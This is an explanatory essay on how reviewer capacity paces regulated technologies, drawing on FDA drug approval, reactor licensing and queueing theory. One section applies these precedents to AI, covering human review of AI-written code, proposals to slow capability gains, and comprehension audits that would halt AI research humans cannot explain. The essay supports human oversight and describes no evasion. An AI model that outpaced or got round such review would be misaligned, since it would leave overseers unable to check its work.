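# When reviewers set the pace: drug approval, reactor licensing and aircraft certification as precedents for overseeing AI

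## How the number of reviewers can set the pace of a technology

In some industries, a company may not sell or operate a new product until a government agency has approved it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews aircraft designs. Each agency has a limited number of specialists, and each application takes many hours of their work. If companies submit applications faster than the staff can review them, new products reach the public only as quickly as the staff can work. In all three industries, people still dispute how often this happens and whether the delay makes the public any safer.

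### Permission before, penalties after

Lawyers call this arrangement a permit regime. A statute bans an activity and gives an agency the power to allow it, on terms the agency sets. Ruhl and Biber (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, agree with the legal scholar Richard Epstein that this power is enormous. Drugs and aircraft come under a strict version called approval regulation, in which a firm must carry out required tests and obtain the regulator's consent before it sells anything. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to apply the same system to AI, notes that in some industries the requirement also covers development.

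The alternative is to let firms sell first and act on violations or injuries later, through inspections, fines and lawsuits. Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937 one firm sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, and the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale.

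A shortage of officials delays products that need a permit before they can be sold or used. Where officials enforce the rules afterwards, a shortage means they catch fewer violations, but it doesn't delay the products.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) named four considerations for choosing between safety regulation and liability in court: whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. A firm that could injure more people than it could afford to compensate has too little reason to be careful if it faces only the threat of lawsuits. But a regulator may also misjudge the risk, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using regulation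 and liability together is generally best.

### Why a queue forms

An imaginary agency receives ten applications a month but has a review capacity of eight, meaning its staff can properly examine only eight in that time. The backlog grows by two a month, so after three years 72 applications are waiting. A company that files then has to wait nine months while the staff work through the applications ahead of it. The wait grows by three months every year for as long as ten applications keep arriving each month, even though the reviewers work as quickly and carefully as before.

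The pile is the backlog of applications received but not yet decided. Throughput is the number of decisions an agency completes in a given time. Here it is eight a month, and it would still be eight if companies filed fifteen applications a month. In practice the backlog would probably not grow forever, because some companies would see the wait and never file. The agency's statistics would not include the products those companies never submitted. Published average waits also lag behind the current wait. Applications decided at the end of the third year have waited about seven months, because they were filed when the backlog was smaller, but a new application at that point faces a wait of nine months.

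Waits appear even where capacity exceeds arrivals. Applications come in bunches, some take far longer than others, and reviewers who sit idle in a quiet week cannot save those hours for a crowded one. The simplest formula in queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, is

average time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For an invented agency that can finish ten applications a month, it gives:

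| Arrivals per month | Share of capacity in use | Average time from filing to decision | Average number in review or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |

In every row, the examination takes a tenth of a month on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. From the top row to the bottom, arrivals rise by less than a quarter, but the total time becomes twenty times as long. An agency will therefore have long waits if it keeps its staff fully busy, which a legislature might prefer in order to save money. Still, in all three rows, as many products come out each month as go in. Review delays them but does not limit their number until arrivals exceed capacity.

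The formula assumes that applications arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones), that a single reviewer or team handles one file at a time, and that no applicant gives up. It applies only when capacity exceeds the arrival rate and enough time has passed for the averages to settle, so it cannot describe the agency whose backlog reached 72. Real agencies have many specialists working in parallel and don't meet most of these conditions. Their exact figures would differ, but delays would still rise steeply near full capacity.

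The table's last column follows from Little's law, by which the average number of applications in review equals the arrival rate times the average time in review. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, provided the system is stable. An outsider can use it to work out a figure an agency does not publish. For example, if 120 applications are pending and ten arrive each month, the average time to a decision is about twelve months.

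### The hours behind each decision

An agency's capacity depends on how much work it puts into each application. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the reviewer hours each one needs, and C is the reviewer hours available. Naito offers this as a hypothesis and has not calibrated it on data. Suppose the agency that finishes eight applications a month has 1,600 reviewer hours and spends 200 on each. It could finish all ten by spending 160 on each instead. The backlog would stop growing and the agency's figures would improve, but every application would get a fifth less review time.

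Patents offer unusually good evidence on what such a cut does. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used records of 1.4 million US applications to follow individual examiners through their careers. Each time an examiner moves up a pay grade, the Patent Office allots ten to fifteen percent less time per application, so examiners near the top get about half the hours that juniors get for the same work. As an examiner's time fell by half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so easier applications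 do not explain these results.

The result is partly due to patent law, which requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state a ground for refusal. Drug law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so a hurried drug reviewer might just as easily refuse an application or return it with questions. The patent study is therefore good evidence that review time affects the quality of a decision, but weaker evidence that a rushed agency will always approve.

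### What a government can do about a backlog

Hiring more reviewers lets an agency process more applications without spending less time on each. When the agency is near full capacity, even a small increase can greatly shorten the wait. If 9.9 applications arrive a month, raising capacity from 10 to 10.5 a month cuts the average time from ten months to under two. New reviewers need training and salaries, however, which are often funded by user fees charged to applicants. The savings from better-staffed review may exceed the expense. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, researchers estimated that doubling US patent examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

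Hiring more reviewers helps much less when their workload grows exponentially. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays the point at which work exceeds capacity by only 2.6 years, whereas halving the growth rate would roughly double the time remaining. This applies to fields where anyone can submit an application at little cost. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A new drug or reactor needs years of testing or design before anyone can file, so such a surge is less likely.

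A deadline, or review clock, does not add reviewer hours. Staff can meet it by working longer or dropping unnecessary steps, but also by examining less. Much then depends on the default at expiry, which is what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, so delay favored the applicant. If the default is refusal, an overloaded agency keeps good products off the market. Since 1992, after years of backlog, the FDA has combined deadlines with user fees. American Action Forum's *Primer*, a largely favorable account by a US policy group, still mentions the risk that deadline pressure could reduce deliberation late in a review.

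An agency can also demand less evidence from everyone, which makes every review shorter and shallower. Or it can exempt the smaller cases, which preserves the depth of review for large ones but leaves the rest with no review at all. The law professors Eric Biber and J. B. Ruhl describe an extreme case in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. The US Clean Air Act requires permits above a set level of emissions, often 100 tons a year, which for traditional pollutants meant thousands of refineries and other large plants. For greenhouse gases, the Environmental Protection Agency at one point estimated that six million sources might need a permit, and it tried to defer the requirement for nearly all of them. Industry sued, which Biber and Ruhl describe as partly a gamble that the full load would overwhelm the permit system. A milder way to cut the load is to discourage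 repeat filings. In a proposal published by The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman would limit repeat patent applications and give examiners more time for each application.

An agency can delegate reviews to people outside it, often the applicant's own employees. The FAA, for example, lets units inside aircraft companies make certification findings on its behalf. Delegation can add many hours of review by people who know the product better than any official. But the depth of the review then depends on how freely those people can find fault with their employer, and the agency's staff spend more of their time overseeing these reviewers and less examining the product.

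A second, lighter approach works best where harms are small or similar. The US Army Corps of Engineers has issued general permits that let anyone fill wetlands under certain circumstances without submitting paperwork. The Corps does its review once, when it writes the permit, and doesn't examine individual cases. Some agencies instead speed up their review of important applications, but without more staff, this mostly shifts the wait to other applicants.

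A government can also accept the delay, which keeps reviews thorough but harms applicants and the people who would have used the product. Biber and Ruhl point out that a burdensome process can screen out harmful projects that offer little benefit. It can also screen out small firms that cannot afford to wait, however good their products are.

### Three claims about slow review

People arguing over regulation often move from the claim that review takes a long time to the claims that review capacity is the binding limit and that slower review makes products safer, but each of the three can be true without the others.

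The calendar time a review takes is a poor measure of the effort spent on it. A US patent application can take several years to reach a decision, but Frakes and Wasserman report that an examiner spends an average of only nineteen hours on it.

The number of reviewers limits the pace of a technology only if adding reviewers would bring products out sooner or in greater number. Often a review is held up because the applicant has to finish a test or answer a question, and sometimes a firm with an approval has no customers. The best test is to see how throughput changes when staffing changes and little else does. Even if throughput rises, the effect on the technology may be modest. If a product takes eight years to develop and one to review, halving the review time shortens the total by about six percent.

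Nobody examines an application while it sits in a queue, so 200 hours of review after a nine-month wait provide the same scrutiny as 200 hours begun at once, except that new information may have emerged elsewhere in the meantime. More hours of review may well make products safer, but showing this requires evidence on injuries and accidents, which the patent study cannot provide, and an account of the harm people suffer while a useful product is delayed.

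### Holding development to what people can check

People now ask these questions about AI because AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and humans struggle to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code it merges. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up, with outside evaluators to confirm that companies take that time.

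An oversight-limited pace is a rate of development no faster than human reviewers can check. Developers would slow the flow of work to what reviewers can handle, so that the backlog doesn't grow and reviews don't become less thorough. Any such limit at the drug, reactor and aircraft agencies was a by-product of staffing, but for AI it would be deliberate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out one version in detail. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, development of that piece, and any release that depends on it, would stop until they could.

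## Drug approvals before user fees, 1962 to 1992

Thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe around 1960, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because she judged the testing inadequate. Under the 1938 law, the drug would have gone on sale if the FDA had let a 60-day deadline pass. The law also left drug trials almost unsupervised. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 study of the disputes that followed, reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets and about 20,000 patients took the drug. Ten American women who took these tablets in the first three months of pregnancy had babies with deformities.

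Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Firms now needed the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and they had to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that it was effective as well as safe. The FDA also had to approve each drug before a firm could sell it. The law gave the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, unless both sides agreed to an extension. If the FDA missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

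Drug applications grew much longer. Seidman quotes figures for one company, Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1962 application for a contraceptive ran to 12,370 pages, and its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000.

### From the first trial to approval

Before testing a drug on people, a firm sends the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. Testing can begin after 30 days unless the agency decides that the study is unsafe, according to *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). A shortage of reviewers therefore need not delay the firm at this stage, because it can go ahead if the FDA hasn't objected by the deadline.

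The trials usually have three phases. The first involves a few healthy volunteers and patients, the second a limited number of patients with the disease, and the third as many as 3,000 patients. These phases take years, mostly spent recruiting, treating and following patients. The FDA estimated in the 1970s that about 90 percent of investigational drugs never got past the second phase.

The firm then files a new drug application. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) describes a team of at least three reviewers: a medical officer for the human trials, a pharmacologist for the animal tests and a chemist for the manufacturing process. Field inspectors visit the factory, and FDA laboratories check the firm's methods for testing the drug's purity and strength. The agency then sends a letter that approves the drug or lists what is missing. The application waits on FDA staff from filing until that letter,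 then on the firm until it replies, and many applications go through this cycle more than once.

### How long approval took

In June 1979 GAO told Congress that drug approval took about 20 months on average, while the FDA's own figure was 34. The FDA had averaged the 80 applications it approved in fiscal 1978, including some that had been pending for years. GAO had followed the 132 applications filed in 1975, and its average left out the slowest ones because only 69 had been approved by May 1979.

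Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, used FDA records of new drugs and biologics, which are medicines made from living sources. Their figures give a longer view:

| Applications counted | Mean months to approval | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in 1975 and approved by May 1979 (GAO) | 20 | |
| Approved in fiscal 1978 (FDA, reported by GAO) | 34 | |
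| New drugs and biologics, 1979–86 (Berndt and colleagues) | 34 | 27 |
| New drugs and biologics, 1987–92 (Berndt and colleagues) | 28 | 24 |
| Filed in 1987 and approved by May 1995 (GAO) | 33 | |
| Filed in 1992 and approved by May 1995 (GAO) | 19 | |

*Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, by the industry association BIO, gives a median approval time of 29 months for the late 1980s. This is probably too high. Berndt and colleagues found a median of 24 months for 1987–92. BIO's figure is close to their mean of 28 months, which a few very slow approvals pulled up. BIO's document also refers to an FDA promise to cut approval times "from 20 months to 12 months."

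BIO blames the delays on a mounting workload, but the number of new drug applications was not rising. Firms filed 132 in 1975, 142 in 1987 and 103 in 1992. But the applications had become much longer, and reviewers' other duties may have grown. In 1977 the FDA had 164 reviewers for new drugs, including 74 medical officers. BIO's figure of 1,277 full-time posts in 1992 covers the whole drug review program, so the two numbers cannot be compared to measure staff growth.

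Roughly 250 applications were open at any time from 1987 to 1992, including those that had gone back to the firm for more data. This estimate uses Little's law, which multiplies the arrival rate by the average time each application stayed open. About ten applications arrived each month, and GAO's figures imply that each took about 26 months to reach its last recorded decision.

Approval times were already falling before user fees began. Berndt and colleagues estimate an underlying decline of 1.7 percent a year. GAO's figures show a sharper fall. GAO did not try to identify the cause, but some of the fall may reflect a drop of more than a quarter in applications, which can shorten a queue considerably.

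### The drug lag

In the early 1970s critics began to argue that the 1962 amendments harmed patients by delaying useful medicines or preventing firms from developing them. They called this the drug lag.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. He assumed that drug regulation in the two countries had been much more alike before 1962 than afterwards. As Seidman recounts, Wardell found that the United States lagged considerably behind Britain in the number of drugs. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs Americans lacked and concluded that patients should generally have had access to them. British doctors told him these drugs were important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. Britain had more harmful drug reactions, but Wardell judged that the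 benefits of earlier access outweighed them.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the amendments' overall effect. He modeled how many new chemical compounds firms would have introduced without the amendments, given the growth in demand for drugs, and found that the actual number was substantially lower. He also used what doctors and patients bought to estimate how much they valued drugs. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on drugs that did not work, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

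The FDA replied that innovation had begun to decline before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier decline. He also answered that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. Senators objected that sales are a poor guide to medical value because doctors often prescribe badly. This is a serious problem for the dollar estimates but matters less for the count of new drugs. Comparing the years before and after 1962 also cannot separate the law's effects from those of other changes at the time. Firms might have tested drugs more carefully after thalidomide even if Congress had done nothing.

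Peltzman was more tentative about safety. He thought the amendments had not yet brought significant safety benefits or held back any extraordinary medical advance. An economist on a government review panel concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

GAO found better evidence that American approvals were slow. It compared approval times for 14 important drugs that the FDA had approved between July 1975 and February 1978. The average was 5 months in Britain, 12 in Switzerland, 16 in Canada, 17 in Norway, 23 in the United States and 28 in Sweden. Late filing does not explain every case. The maker of prazosin, a blood pressure drug, applied in the United States two months before it applied in Britain, but Britain approved the drug 32 months sooner.

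GAO also reported that 13 of the 14 drugs had been available earlier in at least one of the five foreign countries. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because if all six countries had been equally fast, one of the other five would still have come before the United States about five times out of six. The FDA's parent department complained that the sample favored drugs approved abroad first. But the gap with Britain was large, and in 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered potential gains. He described the lag as an inevitable result of the legal standards for safety and effectiveness. By 1994 the gap had reversed, and the median for new compounds was 30 months in Britain and 18 in the United States.

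### The case of beta-blockers

The best-known example of the drug lag concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The FDA approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official could block them, distrusted whatever drug companies told him, and believed there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency's managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970 by reassigning reviewers, and approvals followed. A government inquiry later found that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline staff hostile to the industry, but it did not find that the industry controlled the agency.

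American doctors already had one beta-blocker, propranolol. British doctors could also prescribe practolol and oxprenolol, which had fewer side effects on the heart and lungs and suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol. But Britain's experience with practolol also supports the case for caution, because the drug turned out to seriously damage some patients' eyes and abdomens. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

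Critics of the FDA have claimed that delays in approving beta-blockers led to thousands of American deaths a year. Such estimates typically multiply the number of heart attack survivors by the share of deaths that the drugs prevent, and then by the length of the delay. This assumes that most eligible patients would have received the drugs as soon as they were approved, which rarely happens. The estimates also tend to leave out propranolol, which doctors were free to prescribe for uses the FDA had not approved. The large trials that established the benefit after heart attacks reported their results only around 1981, so a faster review in 1972 would not have given doctors that evidence. The delay may well have led to deaths, but these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

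### How much was due to too few reviewers?

Applications filed in 1975 took 20 months to win approval, and GAO attributed 17 of those months to the FDA and three to industry. Applications spent much of the FDA's time waiting. In 1978 medical officers spent only 26 percent of their working time on applications to sell drugs. They spent the rest on applications to run trials, safety problems with drugs already on sale, guidelines, committees and letters from Congress. The 26 percent was equivalent to about 20 full-time doctors for some 120 new applications a year. That allowed at most about two months of a doctor's time for each, because the same doctors also worked on changes to existing drugs.

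The work was also unevenly spread, with about half the medical officers handling 84 percent of the new applications. Chemists' reviews took the longest, at 17 months on average in a sample of 25, partly because factory inspections and laboratory checks were slow. Processing and typing the chemists' evaluations and letters sometimes took more than four months. New reviewers needed about two years of training, so hiring could not quickly reduce the delays.

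*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) offers the most direct evidence on staffing. It studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or industry. This is good evidence that review capacity limited the speed of approvals. But other reforms took place as the staff grew, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with BIO's report that the review program gained 1,088 posts between 1992 and 2002. At 3.3 months per hundred, those posts would have cut review times by 36 months, more than the average review originally took. Either each new hire helped less than the last, or the two sources count different staff.

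Companies contributed to the delays too. Of the 132 applications filed in 1975, the FDA sent 129 back for more data, some as many as four times. Firms blamed vague guidelines and reviewers who asked for different things, and GAO agreed that the guidelines needed work. But when GAO asked about 27 applications that were still unapproved after about 40 months, companies generally accepted the FDA's criticisms. They planned to fix only 15 of the applications and gave ten of those a low priority. The FDA complained that some firms used its reviewers to find out whether a drug was acceptable. GAO's 1995 report still attributed about 20 percent of the approval time to sponsors for approved drugs filed between 1987 and 1992.

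Some of the delay was deliberate caution. FDA officials told GAO that critical congressional hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made reviewers more conservative and led them to demand more detail. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find one hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug. People injured by a drug can testify, but patients who die for lack of one seldom know it exists. Mistaken approvals were also hard to undo because the FDA could not quickly remove a drug from the market if the maker objected.

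The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives another reason for regulators to be cautious. He told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that doctors who lose confidence in new drugs will prescribe fewer of them and go back to older drugs or surgery. One bad approval can therefore damage trust in many good drugs, so a cautious regulator protects the market as well as patients. Carpenter's later work also suggests that reviewers move faster when they know the applicant. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analyzes 766 new drugs and attributes much of large firms' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them.

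More reviewers would probably have shortened the wait for a decision by many months, but they would have done much less to shorten the total time to market. Berndt and colleagues note that human trials typically take two to four times as long as the FDA's review. A 2020 study, reported by the Center for Biosimilars, found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, while the time from first human trial to approval stayed at about eight years. More reviewers alone also would not have ended the four-year gap in heart drugs while one official could block them all.

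### AIDS and the agreement on fees

The FDA created a priority review in 1975 to speed up important drugs, but in 1977 these drugs still took 24 months on average, compared with 27 for others. The agency then set targets and changed its procedures. GAO's 1981 report *Results Encouraging but Progress Slow* found that important drugs filed in fiscal 1979 and 1980 moved 36 percent faster than those filed in 1976 and 1977. That may overstate the gain, since the slowest of the recent applications were probably still pending.

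The AIDS epidemic changed the politics of drug approval, because patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment could now speak publicly about the harm caused by delay. In 1987 the FDA approved zidovudine (AZT), the first AIDS drug, less than four months after its maker applied. That year it also issued rules that let doctors give promising experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside trials. In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. Later that month, the agency issued rules that allowed approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second phase of trials. In 1992 it adopted a "parallel track" that gave experimental drugs to AIDS patients who could not join a trial. It also began to allow approval based on indirect signs of benefit, such as laboratory measurements, if firms confirmed the benefit later.

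Most of these routes shortened the trials or gave patients drugs before approval, so they did not require more reviewers. Priority review did depend on staff time. GAO estimated that the FDA approved priority applications filed between 1987 and 1992 ten months sooner than comparable standard ones, but moving reviewers to those drugs could not clear the backlog of other applications.

Drug companies had a strong financial reason to help pay for more staff. One industry source told GAO in 1980 that each month of waiting cost a firm about $200,000 in clinical studies, not counting lost sales. According to BIO, firms agreed to user fees on condition that the fees were reasonable, all the money went to improving drug review, and the FDA committed to specific time targets. Congress enacted the agreement as PDUFA in October 1992.

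## Reactor licensing from the boom to the standstill, 1954 to 2008

The FDA received a fairly steady number of drug applications before user fees. Reactor regulators had a rush of applications in the late 1960s and another in the early 1970s, but after 1978 they received no applications for new plants for almost thirty years. Critics of the regulators have long blamed that standstill on slow licensing.

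The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also ran the nuclear weapons program, the job of both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe.

### Two licenses for every reactor

A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to load fuel and run it. The AEC would grant the permit on an unfinished design if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and it left many technical questions for later. In *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Ehrlich (1979) reports that engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor by the permit review. Construction could therefore start early, but regulators might still demand changes to a half-built plant.

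*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of the AEC's regulators, describes the permit review as it stood in 1964. The staff first checked that the application was complete. They then examined the site, the safety systems and the containment building, meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 15 outside experts who usually met for three days a month, reviewed the same application separately. Congress had made the committee's review compulsory in 1957, after the AEC's staff judged an experimental type of reactor near Detroit less cautiously than the committee did. Finally, a three-person licensing board held a public hearing, even if nobody objected to the plant. As construction neared its end, the staff and the committee reviewed the completed design, and the board held a second hearing only if someone asked for one.

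An application could be delayed at any of these stages. By the 1970s the staff sent each utility two rounds of questions, usually several hundred in all, and then waited for the answers. Two projects stalled because the US Geological Survey was late with its reports. A state could withhold its own approval after the federal review had ended. The operating review ran alongside construction, so it caused no delay if it ended before the plant was built.

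By the mid-1970s regulators had a target of about 21 months for a permit. If they missed it, the utility simply kept waiting.

### The boom and the backlog

American utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse had set off the rush by selling complete plants at fixed prices, on which they lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

In 1964 the AEC had 32 engineers to review reactor applications. It more than doubled that number by the end of 1967, but then Presidents Johnson and Nixon restricted federal hiring and the growth almost stopped. Between 1965 and 1970 the whole regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as many cases. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, appealed to Nixon in person for more reviewers and got little. The average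 permit review took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months in 1970.

Staff shortages only partly explain why reviews took so long. Peter Morris, who ran the licensing division, told an industry meeting in 1967 that his staff could finish an uncontested review in seven months if they received a "perfect application", but they never received one. The reactors were also much larger than any that had run before. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) notes that utilities were ordering plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when operating experience extended only to about 200. In a reactor that size, a melting core might break through the containment building, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system.

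Nobody had shown that an emergency cooling system would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict the course of an accident. The agency held 135 days of hearings before settling its cooling rules. More reviewers could not have determined whether the cooling would work without better experiments, and the AEC had diverted money from that research to a different type of reactor.

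Ehrlich's figures show how applications and review times changed in the 1970s. The third column gives the number of reactors that utilities themselves had postponed by January 1978, some indefinitely.

| Year | Reactors in newly accepted applications | Later postponed by the utility | Average months of review for permits issued that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18 | | 20 |
| 1971 | 12 | 4 | 21 |
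| 1972 | 6 | 2 | 35 |
| 1973 | 32 | 16 | 34 |
| 1974 | 40 | 27 | 31 |
| 1975 | 9 | 5 | 26 |
| 1976 | 7 | | 25 |
| 1977 | 4 | | 39 |

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The jump in review times in 1972 followed a court case. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. Until then, the AEC had looked almost entirely at radiation. Its staff already had more applications than they could handle, and the agency feared broader reviews would cause long delays. It therefore decided to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if someone raised them.

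Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC, and in July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The judges held that the AEC could not wait "like an umpire" for others to argue about the environment. Its boards had to consider environmental effects even when nobody objected to a plant. The AEC also had to do its own weighing of each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, even where another agency had already approved the plant's discharges. The court rejected the AEC's plan to put off these reviews until March 1971. Plants that had received construction permits before 1970 would also need an environmental review before going into full operation.

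The AEC chose not to appeal. It held up licenses while it rewrote its procedures, and its staff then had to prepare environmental studies for plants already in the queue. Ehrlich's figures include construction permits issued in 1972, so Wikipedia's article on the case probably oversimplifies when it describes an eighteen-month halt for all nuclear plants. The disruption was serious but temporary. Environmental reviews averaged 24 months for reactors whose applications the AEC accepted in 1970, 11 months for those from 1972, and 14 months for those from 1973 and 1974.

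Licensing stopped again in 1976 after a court struck down a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. Regulators suspended permits and licenses for more than three months until they had a new rule. In both cases a legal defect delayed every application at once, so a larger staff would have helped mainly with the work that followed.

### A separate regulator

Critics had complained since the 1950s that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it was supposed to promote. AEC officials usually replied that a separate regulator might make sense in five or ten years. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could help speed up licensing, and in 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January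 1975, took over licensing and safety.

The split did not obviously slow the reviews. Permits issued in 1975 and 1976 took less time than those issued from 1972 to 1974, although the AEC had done much of the work on the later permits before the split.

### Three Mile Island and the plants that waited

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped.

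After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped granting operating licenses while it worked out what to change. It began to allow fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980 and granted the next full-power license that August, about 17 months after the accident. Over the following nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors. The pause delayed plants that were finished or nearly so, but most of them eventually ran. The accident also led to stricter rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, which affected plants for much longer than the pause did.

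One of the new rules required a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of each plant. The NRC could not force state and local governments to take part, which let them block a finished reactor. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that evacuation would be impossible. Shoreham had received its construction permit in 1973 and later got a license for low-power operation, but its owner finally agreed, in return for concessions from the state, never to run it.

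The owners of Seabrook, in New Hampshire, applied for a construction permit in 1973 and received it in 1977. A dispute between federal agencies then stopped construction for more than half a year, according to the Cato Institute. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the governor of neighboring Massachusetts refused to cooperate on evacuation because crowds on the nearby beaches could not get away in time. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could judge an evacuation plan written by the utility alone, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. Seabrook received its operating license in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied for the construction permit. The delays at both plants came from a political dispute over whether they should run at all, rather than from a backlog of files awaiting review.

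### Did licensing stop nuclear power?

In 1978 the Carter administration proposed a bill to speed up licensing. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* argued for reform by claiming that a new reactor took twelve to fifteen years and that regulation accounted for the "overwhelming majority" of that time.

Government studies from the same period do not support this. *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* (Keller, 1977), a GAO report, put the total lead time at about ten years, including two for planning and six for construction. The permit review took 24 months on average if nobody contested the application and 29 months if someone did. The operating review overlapped with construction. Even if regulators had granted every permit on the day the utility applied, a reactor would have taken about eight years.

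Ehrlich also tried to find out why projects fell behind schedule. For 24 projects that had recently received permits, the review ran an average of 10 months past the NRC's target, mostly because of unresolved safety and environmental questions. For 84 reactors under construction in August 1977, he compared each utility's original date for loading fuel with its latest one, which was 26 months later on average.

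| Cause of delay during construction | Average months per reactor |
|---|---|
| Utility reconsidered its need for power | 7.1 |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 |
| Government, including courts and state referendums | 5.0 |
| Problems managing the project | 4.7 |
| Labor and materials | 2.0 |
| Unknown | 2.3 |

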